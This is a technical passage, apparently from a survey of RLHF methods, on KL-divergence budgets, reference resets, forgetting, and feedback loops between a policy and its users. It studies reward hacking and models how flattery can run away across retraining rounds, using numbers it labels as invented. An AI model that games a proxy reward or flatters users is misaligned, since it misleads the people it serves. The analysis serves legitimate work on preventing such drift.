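Training on a new task can also damage skills that the new reward does not measure. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, following instructions and programming. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

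The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between learning a new skill and keeping old ones. With reinforcement learning, which had no KL term, the old skills stayed nearly unchanged as the new one improved. With supervised fine-tuning, the models lost old skills as they learned, most sharply in mathematics.

To find out what determines how much a model forgets, Shenfeld and colleagues built a small test that they could repeat hundreds of times. They trained a simple network to classify pictures of clothing and to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. For an even digit, any even number counted as a correct answer. The researchers then trained the network further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing.

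A quadratic function of the divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), and the same curve fitted both training methods. Changes in the network's weights or internal activations predicted forgetting much less well, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58. For the language models, the quadratic fit had an R² of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the lower value to noisy estimates of accuracy and divergence.

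These figures use KL(π0‖π), the direction that is more sensitive to the loss of old behaviour. The usual direction did nearly as well in the digit test, with an R² of 0.93. A developer can compute either direction using only prompts from the new task, and so can monitor the divergence during training without collecting examples of every old skill.

The digit test also shows how training can increase divergence without improving accuracy. Suppose the original network, when shown an even digit, spreads its answers evenly over the five even digits, all of which count as correct. Supervised training that labels every even picture "0" moves the policy by KL(π‖π0) = ln 5, or 1.61 nats, but accuracy stays the same. Reinforcement learning gives every correct answer the same reward, so the reward does not favour "0".

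Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this under idealised conditions. If each reply receives a reward of either 1 or 0, reinforcement learning converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL(π‖π0). This policy is the reference restricted to its correct replies, and it diverges from the reference by ln(1/p), where p is the reference's success rate. A model that solves a problem a quarter of the time must therefore move at least 1.39 nats from the reference to solve it every time. Supervised training on answers from another source can move the model much further, because it must also copy their wording.

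Two further tests support this explanation. Supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the original network's answers. A network trained on the answers of a reinforcement-learned network also showed the same trade-off as that network. The policy that training produces seems to matter more than the algorithm. The researchers do not know why a large divergence on one task disrupts others, and they had not tested the largest models.

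### A less regular relation

In a similar comparison, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but they found a weaker link between forgetting and divergence. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on following instructions, general knowledge or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, and measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, including two safety tests. In one extreme case, before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 in a conversation test. It won none after supervised training on Countdown and 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

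Across all their models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL(π0‖π) and forgetting was 0.52. That corresponds to an R² of only 0.27 for a straight-line fit, far below the R² of 0.71. The table gives the results for two of the smaller models. Each cell shows the divergence and then the drop on other tasks, in percentage points. "Own answers" means supervised training on correct answers from the initial model, and "other answers" means supervised training on correct answers from a larger one.

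| Model and new task | Own answers | Other answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, instructions | 52.4; 6.9 | 61.1; 26.2 | 2.6; 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, knowledge | 39.3; 34.6 | 48.4; 28.9 | 4.1; 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7; 25.3 | 1,254.7; 24.2 | 70.6; −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, instructions | 25.0; 3.0 | 47.8; 6.2 | 1.5; 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, knowledge | 3.0; 14.0 | 9.2; 11.9 | 0.4; 0.5 |
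| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1; 19.5 | 846.6; 29.5 | 34.9; 0.9 |

In every row, reinforcement learning had by far the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But between the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger divergence caused less forgetting in four of the six rows. The figures are also hard to compare across tasks. Qwen dropped 14 points at a divergence of 3.0 when it learned general knowledge, while Llama had no drop at a divergence of 70.6 when it learned Countdown. Differences in reply length may explain part of this, and Chen and colleagues estimated each divergence from only 100 examples. Still, a budget that prevented forgetting on one task is a poor guide to the right budget for another.

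Their own explanation is that reinforcement learning forgets less because it trains on replies from the current policy. Supervised training on answers from the initial model still caused heavy forgetting, but it caused little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. A simulation with simple bell curves suggests that this protection is limited. Reinforcement learning could shift one part of a distribution towards a new target and leave the rest intact, but it too began to forget when the target was far away.

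### The case against a KL term

A separate KL penalty may be unnecessary if reinforcement learning already keeps a model close to the original. Chen and colleagues trained models with a penalty coefficient of 0.05 and with no penalty, and found about the same trade-off between learning and forgetting, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues' models forgot little without a penalty, and Gao and colleagues' penalty did not improve the best achievable gold score.

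The argument against a KL penalty is strongest where a program can check the answers. The score is then close to the true reward, which removes the main cause of overoptimisation, so the penalty mostly slows learning. DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and GLM-5 omit it in this setting.

When an assistant learns from users' ratings, its reward is a proxy for quality, and the policy can go past the point where actual quality peaks without any sign of trouble in the training score. Even when a program checks the answers, it checks only the answers, so a model can become ruder or start to mix languages without losing reward, as long as its answers are correct. The forgetting studies detect such changes only if their benchmarks measure them, and an average over benchmarks can miss rare but serious changes.

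A penalty may also help for reasons unrelated to reward quality. In one of Shah and colleagues' experiments, it stabilised training on older replies. Developers who drop the penalty can still log the divergence to notice drift they have chosen not to restrain.

### Choosing a budget from pilot runs

Because the best divergence varies with the method, the reward model and the task, a developer has to measure it. A pilot run uses the same reference, prompts, reward and algorithm as the real training, with a budget loose enough for the policy to go past the point where quality peaks. The developer saves copies at a range of divergences and has each one judged by something other than the training reward, ideally by people. Training statistics can't replace these judgements. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, neither a model's loss nor its accuracy at ranking pairs of replies predicted the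 quality of its summaries.

The two formulas show how much a developer gives up by stopping before the peak. If x is the distance d divided by its value at the peak, the share of the peak's gain is x · (2 − x) for best-of-n and x · (1 − ln x) for reinforcement learning, whatever the values of α and β. In terms of KL divergence:

| Divergence, compared with the peak | Gain, best-of-n | Gain, reinforcement learning |
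|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 53% | 68% |
| One quarter | 75% | 85% |
| Half | 91% | 95% |
| Equal | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 83% | 92% |
| Four times | 0% | 61% |

In reinforcement learning, stopping at half the divergence at the peak loses only 5% of the gain, and stopping at a quarter loses 15%. Overshooting by a factor of four loses 39%. When the peak's position is uncertain, a developer should therefore aim below it, especially as a smaller budget also limits other changes.

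The position usually is uncertain. Suppose that a pilot run improves people's ratings by 1.18 at 4 nats and by 1.54 at 16 nats. Dividing each gain by d gives 0.590 and 0.385. According to the formula for reinforcement learning, this ratio falls by β for every unit of ln d, so

β = (0.590 − 0.385)/ln 2 = 0.296 and α = 0.590 + 0.296 · ln 2 = 0.795.

The estimated peak is at d = exp(0.795/0.296 − 1), or about 5.4, which corresponds to 29 nats. If the second gain had been 1.60 instead of 1.54, a difference that could easily be noise, the estimate would have been 40 nats. Two points are therefore too few to locate the peak reliably, and it is worth also judging copies from beyond the peak.

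The developer can then test old skills on the same copies. If accuracy falls by one point at 10 nats and by four points at 20, and the developer will accept a loss of at most one point, the budget is 10 nats. By the formula, this budget still gives about 90% of the gain available at 29 nats. Because KL(π0‖π) may track forgetting better, recording the divergence in both directions makes sense even if the budget limits only one. Neither curve shows how common a rare event could become within the budget, so dangerous replies need a separate check.

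Best-of-n is an easier first test because it requires no training. With 1,000 replies to each prompt, a developer can trace the curve up to 5.9 nats and see whether the reward model starts to fail. The divergence at the peak doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, but the proxy score at the peak may be a rough guide, since the two methods looked more alike when compared by proxy score.

Comparing two reward models on the initial model's replies takes even less work. Wang and colleagues do this to estimate how wrong their training reward might be. They score a small set of replies with the training reward model and a stronger one, and use the average disagreement as a starting value for the errors their method guards against. Because this measures errors only near the reference policy, they allow for larger errors as the policy diverges. The comparison doesn't produce a KL budget by itself,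 but a large initial disagreement is a reason to choose a small budget.

Gao, Rafailov, Wang and their colleagues all used judges with fixed standards. Users' standards can shift after the pilot run, and α, β and the peak would shift with them. A developer can check for this by keeping the saved copies and asking current users to compare the copies' replies to current prompts. If users once preferred the copy at 10 nats and now prefer the one at 5, the old budget has become too large.

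## Which reference to measure from, and when to move it

After several rounds of retraining, a policy can be 0.1 nats from last month's version and more than 1.5 nats from the original model, so the choice of reference matters as much as the size of the budget. For a model that goes through reinforcement learning once, developers usually measure from the model as it was just before that training. If a system keeps learning from its users, its developer can choose other references and move the reference as training goes on.

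### What each reference protects

| Reference | What a limit on divergence from it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model before reinforcement learning | Fluency, variety, and replies that the first reward model can score reliably | Holds back useful changes along with harmful ones |
| Last deployed version | The habits that users have formed with the current assistant | Allows any total drift, given enough releases |
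| Running average of recent versions | Users and training, against sudden changes | Allows slow drift in a steady direction |
| Model of human behaviour | People's ability to predict the system | Copies human mistakes and adds errors of imitation |

The original model is the natural reference as long as the reward model has been trained only on that model's replies, because the scores are most reliable for replies like those. If the developer later retrains the reward model on comparisons of the current assistant's replies, the range of replies it scores reliably shifts, and the original model's replies may fall outside it. Users are another reason to move the reference, since someone who signed up last month has learned the habits of last month's assistant and has never used the original.

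A fixed reference can also preserve the original model's mistakes. Yuan, Yu and colleagues, in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, describe this problem in DPO. For each pair of replies, let m be the log of how much likelier the policy makes the better reply than the worse one, and let m0 be the same quantity for the reference. DPO gives the pair a weight in the gradient of

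1/(1 + exp(β · (m − m0))).

The weight shrinks once the policy does better than the reference, even if the policy still makes the worse reply more likely. If β is 0.1 and the reference makes the worse reply far more likely (m0 = −40), the weight starts at 0.5. By the time m has risen to −10, the weight is only 0.05, although the policy still makes the worse reply about 22,000 times as likely as the better one.

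### Why small updates can add up to a large drift

Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, limits each update separately. It uses actions sampled from the old policy to estimate how an update will change the reward, and this estimate is reliable only if the new policy behaves much like the old one. TRPO therefore maximises the estimated gain while keeping the average KL divergence between the two policies within a limit, typically 0.01 nats.

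Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, replaces the constraint with a rule that takes less computation. It divides each action's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and does not reward pushing this ratio outside a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The ratio can still leave the range, because other samples in the same batch can push it out.

Both limits reset with each update. If a token's probability rises by 20% per update, it goes from one in a million to 50% in 72 updates.

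How far a policy drifts depends on whether its updates point the same way. Suppose that a policy draws a number, such as a steering angle, from a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation σ, and that training moves only the mean. The divergence between two such policies is

KL = (difference between the means)²/(2σ²).

An update of 0.01 nats moves the mean by √0.02, or 0.14, standard deviations. One hundred updates in the same direction move it by 14.1 standard deviations, for a divergence of 100 nats. If each update is equally likely to go in either direction, independently of the others, the movements partly cancel. The squared distance then averages 100 · 0.02σ² = 2σ², and the divergence averages 1 nat.

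In general, n updates of δ nats each add up to n² · δ nats if they all point the same way, and about n · δ if their directions are independent. To keep 100 updates within a total of 1 nat whatever their directions, each update would have to stay within 0.0001 nats. Gao and colleagues saw roughly quadratic growth without a penalty, which is consistent with updates that keep pointing the same way.

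Noise in users' ratings changes direction from one update to the next, so its effects tend to cancel, while a lasting preference or flaw in the reward pushes the policy the same way every time, so its effects add up. Per-update limits are therefore weakest against this steady drift, which developers have most reason to watch.

### Running averages

To keep a running average, the developer averages the parameters of the reference and the current policy after every update, with a weight of η on the old reference and 1 − η on the current policy. With η = 0.99, if the policy moves steadily, the reference trails it by about 99 updates.

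When the reference is a moving average, the budget limits how fast the policy can drift but not how far. In the steering example, a budget of 1 nat lets the policy's mean move up to 1.41 standard deviations from the average. Each update then moves the average 1% of that distance toward the policy, which lets the policy move another 0.014 standard deviations. After 1,000 updates in one direction, the policy can be more than 15 standard deviations, or about 120 nats, from where it started without ever exceeding its budget.

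### What resets do in theory

A reference reset moves the reference all at once, by replacing it with the current policy. If the reward stays the same and each round of training reaches its optimum, the effect follows from the exponential tilt. The first round gives a policy proportional to π0 · exp(r/β). The second round starts from this policy as its reference and multiplies by exp(r/β) again. After k rounds the policy is

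π(y) = π0(y) · exp(k · r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. A single round with the original reference and a penalty of β/k has the same optimum.

In the flattery example, where the original model flatters in 5% of replies and flattery earns a reward of 1, four rounds with β = 1 give these results:

| Round | Share of flattering replies | Divergence from the previous version | Divergence from the original |
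|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.04 nats | 0.04 nats |
| 2 | 28.0% | 0.09 nats | 0.28 nats |
| 3 | 51.4% | 0.12 nats | 0.87 nats |
| 4 | 74.2% | 0.11 nats | 1.66 nats |

The divergence from the previous version falls in the last round, while the total divergence nearly doubles.

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses the same algebra to change a trained model's penalty without retraining it. For each reply, it takes the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference's, raises this to a power λ, and multiplies the reference probability by the result. This gives the optimum for a penalty of β/λ. Applying a λ of 4 to the first-round policy gives 74.2% flattery, the same as four rounds. A language model can only approximate this reweighting for whole replies.

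When users' preferences change, resetting the reference preserves the effects of old feedback until users actively push the other way, whereas a fixed reference lets those effects fade. If the reference is reset after each round, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π0 · exp((r1 + r2 + … + rk)/β), so it reflects the sum of all past rewards. Suppose users reward flattery for two rounds, which raises its share to 28%, and then become indifferent to it. With resets, the share stays at 28% because nothing pushes it down. With the original reference and a β of 0.5, the share would also have reached 28%, but the next full round would bring it back to 5%.

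Resets are riskier still with a hard budget, because each one makes the whole budget available again. For example, if the original model gives a certain reply once in a million times and the budget is 0.1 nats per round, measured from the original, the reply can never exceed 1.2% of cases. With a reset after every round, the limit is 1.2% after the first round, 8.7% after the second, 24% after the third, 44% after the fourth and 66% after the fifth. The policy reaches these limits only if the reward favours the reply strongly enough in each round.

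### What resets do in training

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) found that resets did better than a weaker penalty, although by the formula they should do no better. The researchers used a proxy reward model to train models to summarise Reddit posts. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a gold reward model stood in for human judges, here with 8 billion parameters and about 278,000 labelled pairs of summaries. In the runs with resets, the researchers normally replaced the reference with the current policy every 200 steps.

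The gold model compared the summaries with reference summaries from the dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model won:

| | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| Reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |

The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with resets outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained with a fixed reference. To test whether resets only weaken the penalty, Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of lower values of the penalty coefficient β on the 1-billion-parameter model, and none matched the resets. They also kept the original reference and divided β by the round number, which should give the same optimum as resetting after every round. This schedule did better than a constant β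 but worse than the resets.

In another comparison, they trained one model with resets at β = 0.3 and another without resets at β = 0.06. According to the formula, five rounds of the first should match the second. The proxy scores were similar after 1,200 steps, but the gold score was significantly higher with resets.

Their explanation concerns the path training takes. They argue that reward hacking often means finding a sharp peak in the proxy reward, where small changes to the policy would lower the score considerably. In a run with resets, the gradient was large at the start of each round, while the reward rose quickly, and shrank after the reward levelled off. The policy then became less sensitive to random changes in its parameters, and the proxy scored its replies more accurately. A reset at that point makes this better region the new reference, so the penalty keeps the next round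 close to it, which a weaker penalty towards the original model would not do. Longer rounds also helped, as one would expect if the benefit comes after the reward levels off, but rounds of 400 steps took too much compute for regular use.

The scheduled penalty was not an exact match for the resets, even in theory. The researchers put the KL estimate in the loss and used K3, the standard estimate for this algorithm in the training library TRL. K3 in the loss restrains KL(π0‖π) instead of KL(π‖π0), and the exponential formula does not hold for that direction. In the flattery example, two rounds with β = 1 and a reset would then lead to 47% flattery, while one round with β = 0.5 would lead to 55%. This mismatch may account for part of the gap between the schedule and the resets, but it does not explain why every constant coefficient also did worse.

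Resets were less useful when the researchers trained Qwen models to follow general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano both labelling the training pairs and judging the results. Resets won 17.4% of comparisons with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, against 16.9% for an ordinary KL penalty. The figures were 27.1% against 27.6% with 1.5 billion parameters, and 49.2% against 52.8% with 3 billion. When the researchers repeated the whole process twice with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets lost to the ordinary penalty by 2.8 percentage points in one run and won by 3.9 in the other, which had the most accurate reward model.

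At all three sizes, the best method on this task used no reference. It penalised large gradients directly to steer training away from sharp peaks. This supports the explanation, but the mathematical argument behind it assumes normally distributed actions and a true reward that changes smoothly, and neither assumption fits language well. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the method may favour a flat region where the proxy is wrong.

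ProRL, a 2025 method for long training runs on reasoning problems, resets the reference for a different reason. According to Ackermann and colleagues, the KL term eventually outweighs the reward and learning stalls, so ProRL resets when the reward stops rising. They object that a smaller β should then work equally well, but in their tests it did not. Those tests were on summaries, though, so the two explanations could apply to different tasks.

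### Moving references in direct alignment

In *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) tested both resets and running averages with three direct alignment methods, DPO, IPO and KTO. KTO penalises losses more heavily than it rewards gains. They argue that DPO's loss surface flattens as the policy moves away from the reference. If the probability of good replies has started to fall by then, training has trouble reversing the fall. Moving the reference to the current policy restores the curvature. By the weighting formula above, it also resets every pair's weight to 0.5, including pairs where the policy still prefers the worse reply.

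The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and compared its answers with those of a standard model, using GPT-4 as the judge and correcting for length. When the reference was reset every 32 steps instead of staying fixed, the win rate rose from 18.2% to 27.7% for DPO, from 14.4% to 28.1% for IPO and from 14.2% to 16.5% for KTO. The fixed-reference figures came from an earlier study whose set-up the researchers had copied, so small differences in training could have contributed to the gains.

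The interval between resets mattered a great deal. On Reddit summaries, a smaller Pythia model with a reset every 64 steps lost to ordinary DPO in 59.6% of comparisons and won 30.4%. With a reset every 512 steps, it won 47.4% and lost 42.0%. A running average that moved 80% of the way to the current policy at each step lost 75.4% of comparisons, since a reference that follows the policy this closely hardly restrains it.

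Gorbatovski and colleagues always measured total divergence from the original model, even when the training reference moved. At low divergences, GPT-4 rated replies from fixed and moving references as similar in quality. As divergence grew, quality fell sooner with a fixed reference. At the same β, the policy also drifted further from the original model when the reference moved.

Ackermann and colleagues could not reproduce much of this benefit. In their summarisation test, DPO with resets differed from ordinary DPO by −1.4 to +1.8 percentage points across the four models. They suggest that DPO gains little because it has no separate reward model, and so no sharp peaks for resets to avoid. Gorbatovski's large gains came from general conversation, so the task may also matter.

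### Moving the policy back

*Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues, 2023) instead leaves the original model as the reference and periodically pulls the policy back towards it. The method keeps a running average of the policy during training. At each reset, it replaces the policy with this average, then replaces the average with the original model. The policy loses some of its drift but keeps most of what it has learned.

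The first test of Elastic Reset used a pair of translation models, one from French to English and the other from English to German. Training rewarded only the final German, so the English in between could deteriorate. On BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, an ordinary KL penalty gave 33.2 for the German and 30.8 for the English. Elastic Reset gave 32.9 and 36.3, which left the English as good as before training and the German only slightly worse than with the KL penalty.

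The next test was closer to a real assistant. The researchers trained LLaMA-7B, an open language model, to answer technical questions, with a reward model that had learned from users' upvotes:

| | Gain in reward | Programming problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0 | 11.0% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 0.81 | 7.8% |
| Elastic Reset with the same penalty | 0.96 | 11.0% |

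The programming test has 164 problems, so the difference between the two methods is about five problems. Noukhovitch and colleagues had no gold model or human judges, and they measured the gain in reward with models trained on the same upvotes as the reward model used in training. The higher reward could therefore partly reflect errors these models share. They chose the time between resets by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting, and they say the method is sensitive to this choice.

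For a system that learns continuously, pulling the policy back has an advantage over moving the reference. Each reset partly undoes every change, and the lost part returns only if new feedback rebuilds it, so a change that users no longer want can fade. However, this method does not guarantee a maximum divergence, because the policy can move any distance between resets.

### References learned from people

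When a system acts alongside people, they need to predict what it will do. Two people approaching each other in a narrow corridor pass easily if both step to their own right or both to their own left. Suppose people step right 95% of the time. A robot trained only with copies of itself may settle on the left, which works perfectly among the copies but causes a clash in 95% of encounters with people.

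A KL limit measured from human behaviour favours the convention that people already use. Always stepping right is 0.05 nats from the human policy, while always stepping left is 3.00 nats away. With a budget of 0.1 nats, the robot can step left at most 17.3% of the time and clashes with people in at most 21% of encounters. Researchers at Meta used this idea for the board game Diplomacy, in which players must cooperate with some of their rivals. Their method, piKL, searches for strong moves while penalising divergence from a model of how people play.

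A human reference can also constrain a policy more tightly in some situations than in others. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, trained robot arms on eight tasks, such as inserting a USB plug, while a person watched and could take over the controls. They began with 20 human demonstrations of each task. A network learned to model people's actions in each situation as a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The robot's average action had to stay within κ · σ of the human average, where κ is a constant. People were consistent when picking up an object, so the robot had to copy them closely. Their actions varied more in steps that required precision, so the robot had more freedom to find its own solution.

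If two normal distributions have the same standard deviation σ and their means are κ · σ apart, the KL divergence between them is κ²/2 nats, whatever the value of σ. In its simplest form, this rule therefore works much like a single KL budget for every situation, with more room to move where people vary more. The researchers limited distances because KL divergence has no upper bound and can make training difficult. Their program uses a slightly different rule, which caps the squared distance at 6σ + 0.1. The robot still has more room where σ is larger, but the limit in nats falls as σ rises, from 35 nats at σ = 0.1 to 6 nats at σ = 0.5.

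A separate network sets the multiplier for each situation. It learns at one hundredth the speed of the other networks, because large multipliers had made training unstable.

On the hardest task, hanging a decorative knot on a hook, the robot reached a 100% success rate after 60 minutes, while a method that only imitated people dropped to 40% as it took in more of their clumsy attempts. On another task, closing a bin, removing the human reference delayed learning by about 13 minutes. Replacing the variable multiplier with a constant of 0.5 worked as well at first, but performance later fell as more poor interventions came in. When the researchers moved the bin during the task, the robot still succeeded in 93% of 15 attempts, compared with 7% for pure imitation. These tests show that a human reference can speed up learning without limiting the robot to human skill. They do not measure whether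 people found the robot easier to predict.

The human reference in this system also moves, because the network that models people retrains after every 50 new intervention samples. If operators change their habits to suit the robot, the reference changes too, so it is a poor baseline for judging how the operators have changed. An imitation of people can also allow behaviour that people would never show, so a small divergence from it does not make a system safe.

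### Keeping a fixed reference for audit

In a system that learns from its users, each reference reset makes everything their feedback has changed since the last reset count as zero divergence. Those changes may include improvements that users thought about and wanted, but also effects of a flaw in the reward model or of habits that the assistant itself encouraged. Never resetting avoids this problem, but then every improvement since the first version counts against the budget, which may leave no room for new ones.

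The developer can keep two references instead of choosing one: a moving reference that limits drift in each round of training, and a frozen copy of the original model used only for audit. The basic audit measure is total divergence from the original, which Gorbatovski and colleagues measured while the training reference moved. The frozen copy only has to calculate probabilities for a sample of replies before each reset of the moving reference, so it doesn't need to run alongside the assistant all the time.

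In the earlier table's four rounds of flattery, every round stays within its limit of 0.15 nats. But after the third round the total reaches 0.87 nats, above the audit threshold of 0.5, so the developer postpones the reset until people have compared replies from the original and current models. If they approve of the change, the developer can make the current policy the new training reference and record the reason. If they don't, the developer can return to an earlier version or use decoding-time realignment to undo part of the drift. A λ of 0.5 would reduce flattery from 51% to 19%, but it would also weaken every useful change since the original, because λ applies to all of them.

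A high audit figure is a reason to look at the replies, since harmless changes can also produce one. Suppose a product gets a new name, which the original model would have given once in a million times and the current one gives 90% of the time. The new name alone adds 12.1 nats to the divergence measured on replies about the product. Reviewers can start with the replies that have the largest log ratios, set aside those that only reflect new facts, and look for patterns in the rest.

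The fixed reference can also restrain training, if the developer penalises divergence from both policies:

E[r] − β1 · KL(π‖previous version) − β2 · KL(π‖original).

With a fixed reward and full convergence in each round, the policy approaches the optimum for β2 alone, and β1 only affects how many rounds this takes. In the flattery example with β1 = 1 and β2 = 0.5, the share rises to 9%, 14% and 18% in the first three rounds and approaches 28%. If users then stop rewarding flattery, the share gradually returns to 5%. With resets alone, it would stay where it was.

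The second penalty discourages drift but doesn't cap it, so the policy drifts further if users come to value flattery more. To cap the total drift regardless of what users reward, the developer needs a budget on the divergence from the original, and should raise it only after a review.

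## Feedback loops between a policy and its users

Most of the calculations so far treat the reward as unaffected by training. But when a policy and its users adapt to each other, a policy that flatters more can lead users to reward flattery more. A penalty that was large enough for the original reward may then be too small for the new one.

### A loop with invented numbers

The following loop is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from real users. The reference policy flatters in 5% of replies. In each round, the developer trains the policy to its optimum, always with the original model as the reference, and releases it. Users get used to what they see, so in the next round a flattering reply earns 4 times the current share of flattery, while a plain reply earns nothing. If the current share is q, the exponential tilt gives

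next odds of flattery = (5/95) · exp(4q/β).

In the first round flattery earns only 4 · 0.05 = 0.2. The table compares two fixed penalties with a budget of 0.1 nats.

| Round | Share, β = 1 | Share, β = 0.4 | Divergence, β = 0.4 | Share, budget of 0.1 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 | 5.0% |
| 1 | 6.0% | 8.0% | 0.01 | 17.3% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 10.5% | 0.02 | 17.3% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 13.0% | 0.05 | 17.3% |
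| 4 | 6.4% | 16.2% | 0.09 | 17.3% |
| 5 | 6.4% | 21.1% | 0.16 | 17.3% |
| 6 | 6.4% | 30.2% | 0.33 | 17.3% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 51.9% | 0.89 | 17.3% |
| 8 | 6.4% | 90.5% | 2.40 | 17.3% |
| 9 | 6.4% | 99.8% | 2.97 | 17.3% |

With β = 1, the share of flattery settles near 6.4%. With β = 0.4, it rises by less than five percentage points a round until round five, then goes from 21% to over 90% in three rounds. If the reward had stayed at 0.2, as in the static version of the example, a β of 0.4 would have held flattery at 8.0%. A developer who tests the penalty against a fixed reward would therefore miss the problem.

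A fixed KL penalty doesn't bound drift when the reward grows with drift. A KL budget does, because 0.1 nats allows the same share of flattering responses however much flattery is rewarded. The drawback here is that the policy moves straight to that share, 17.3%, in the first round, which raises the reward for flattery from 0.2 to 0.69. The budget limits the policy's behaviour but not changes in users' tastes.

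### How large a penalty has to be

Let b be the feedback strength, which was 4 above, and p the reference's share of flattery. If F(q) is the share that follows q, then

ln[F/(1 − F)] = ln[p/(1 − p)] + b · q/β.

Differentiating both sides with respect to q gives the slope

F′(q) = (b/β) · F · (1 − F) ≤ b/(4β),

because F · (1 − F) is never more than 1/4. If β is greater than b/4, the slope is below 1 everywhere. Any two starting shares then move closer together in every round, by at least the factor b/(4β), so only one share can reproduce itself and every start leads to it. The loop with β = 1 and b = 4 lies exactly on the boundary. It still has a single stable point, since the slope reaches 1 only where the next share is 50%.

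When β is at least b/4, flattery can settle at only one level, whatever the reference share. For any lower β, there is some reference share (close to 12% if β is just below b/4) at which flattery can settle at either of two levels.

For the 5% reference, a somewhat smaller penalty is enough. Solving the equation numerically gives one stable share of flattery when β is above about 0.74, and two when β is between about 0.50 and 0.74. With β = 0.6, for example, flattery settles at 8.5% if it starts below 35%, and at 97% if it starts above. Below about 0.50, the lower stable share disappears, which is why the loop with β = 0.4 runs away.

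Between those values, the outcome depends on what happened in earlier rounds. Suppose the developer has used β = 0.4 for seven rounds, sees flattery at 52% and raises β to 0.6. That would have been enough at the start, but the share is now above 35%, so it keeps climbing to 97%. To bring it down, the developer would have to raise β above 0.74 or release the original model for one round. The second option works because these imaginary users remember nothing older than the latest release.

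Real users' habits probably change more slowly, which makes the problem harder to notice. If users' expectations move only a tenth of the way towards the latest share in each round, the share with β = 0.4 is 9.1% in round six instead of 30.2%, so a pilot of six monthly updates would look stable. The share takes nearly 40 rounds to pass 20%, but it still ends above 99%.

The developer also doesn't know the feedback strength, b. The loop depends only on the ratio b/β, so if b rises from 4 to 10, a β of 1 produces the same runaway as a β of 0.4 did before.

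### Keeping to a budget inside the loop

The budget column in the table assumes that every release meets the budget. This requires a multiplier of 0.145 in the first round, when flattery earns 0.2, and 0.50 afterwards. The budget holds the share at 17.3%, which no fixed penalty could do. Even with the penalty fixed at 0.50, the slope at that share is 1.14, so each round enlarges any deviation by 14%. A share slightly below 17.3% would fall to about 12%, and one slightly above would climb past 99%.

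Dual ascent can also exceed the budget if it updates the multiplier λ only once per release. With λ starting at 0.4 and a step size of 1, flattery's share over the first six releases is 8.0%, 12.9%, 28.6%, 40.1%, 23.5% and 11.8%. The multiplier falls while flattery is still rare, and by the time it rises again, users have learned to reward flattery. At 40.1%, the divergence is 0.56 nats, more than five times the budget.

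Changing the step size does not help. Close to the budget, the share and the multiplier form a linear system with two growth factors whose product is 1.14 for any step size. At least one factor therefore exceeds 1 in magnitude, so deviations grow. The remedy is to adjust λ several times within a round, using the ratings already collected, and to release the policy only when its measured divergence is within the budget.

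### Retraining as a search for an equilibrium

The general theory of such loops comes from work on prediction. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) study models whose predictions change what they predict. For instance, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model, and Perdomo and colleagues ask when repeated retraining settles down. They call a model performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

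Their main theorem says that retraining converges to a single stable model if

s · L/γ < 1.

The sensitivity s is how far the data shift for each unit of change in the model. L measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the gradient of the loss, and γ is the loss's curvature, or how steeply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. (The paper writes ε for s and β for L, but those letters already have other meanings here.) People must react weakly enough to the model, and the loss must curve sharply enough, that each retraining moves the model less than the previous one did. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most s · L/γ. If this factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold.

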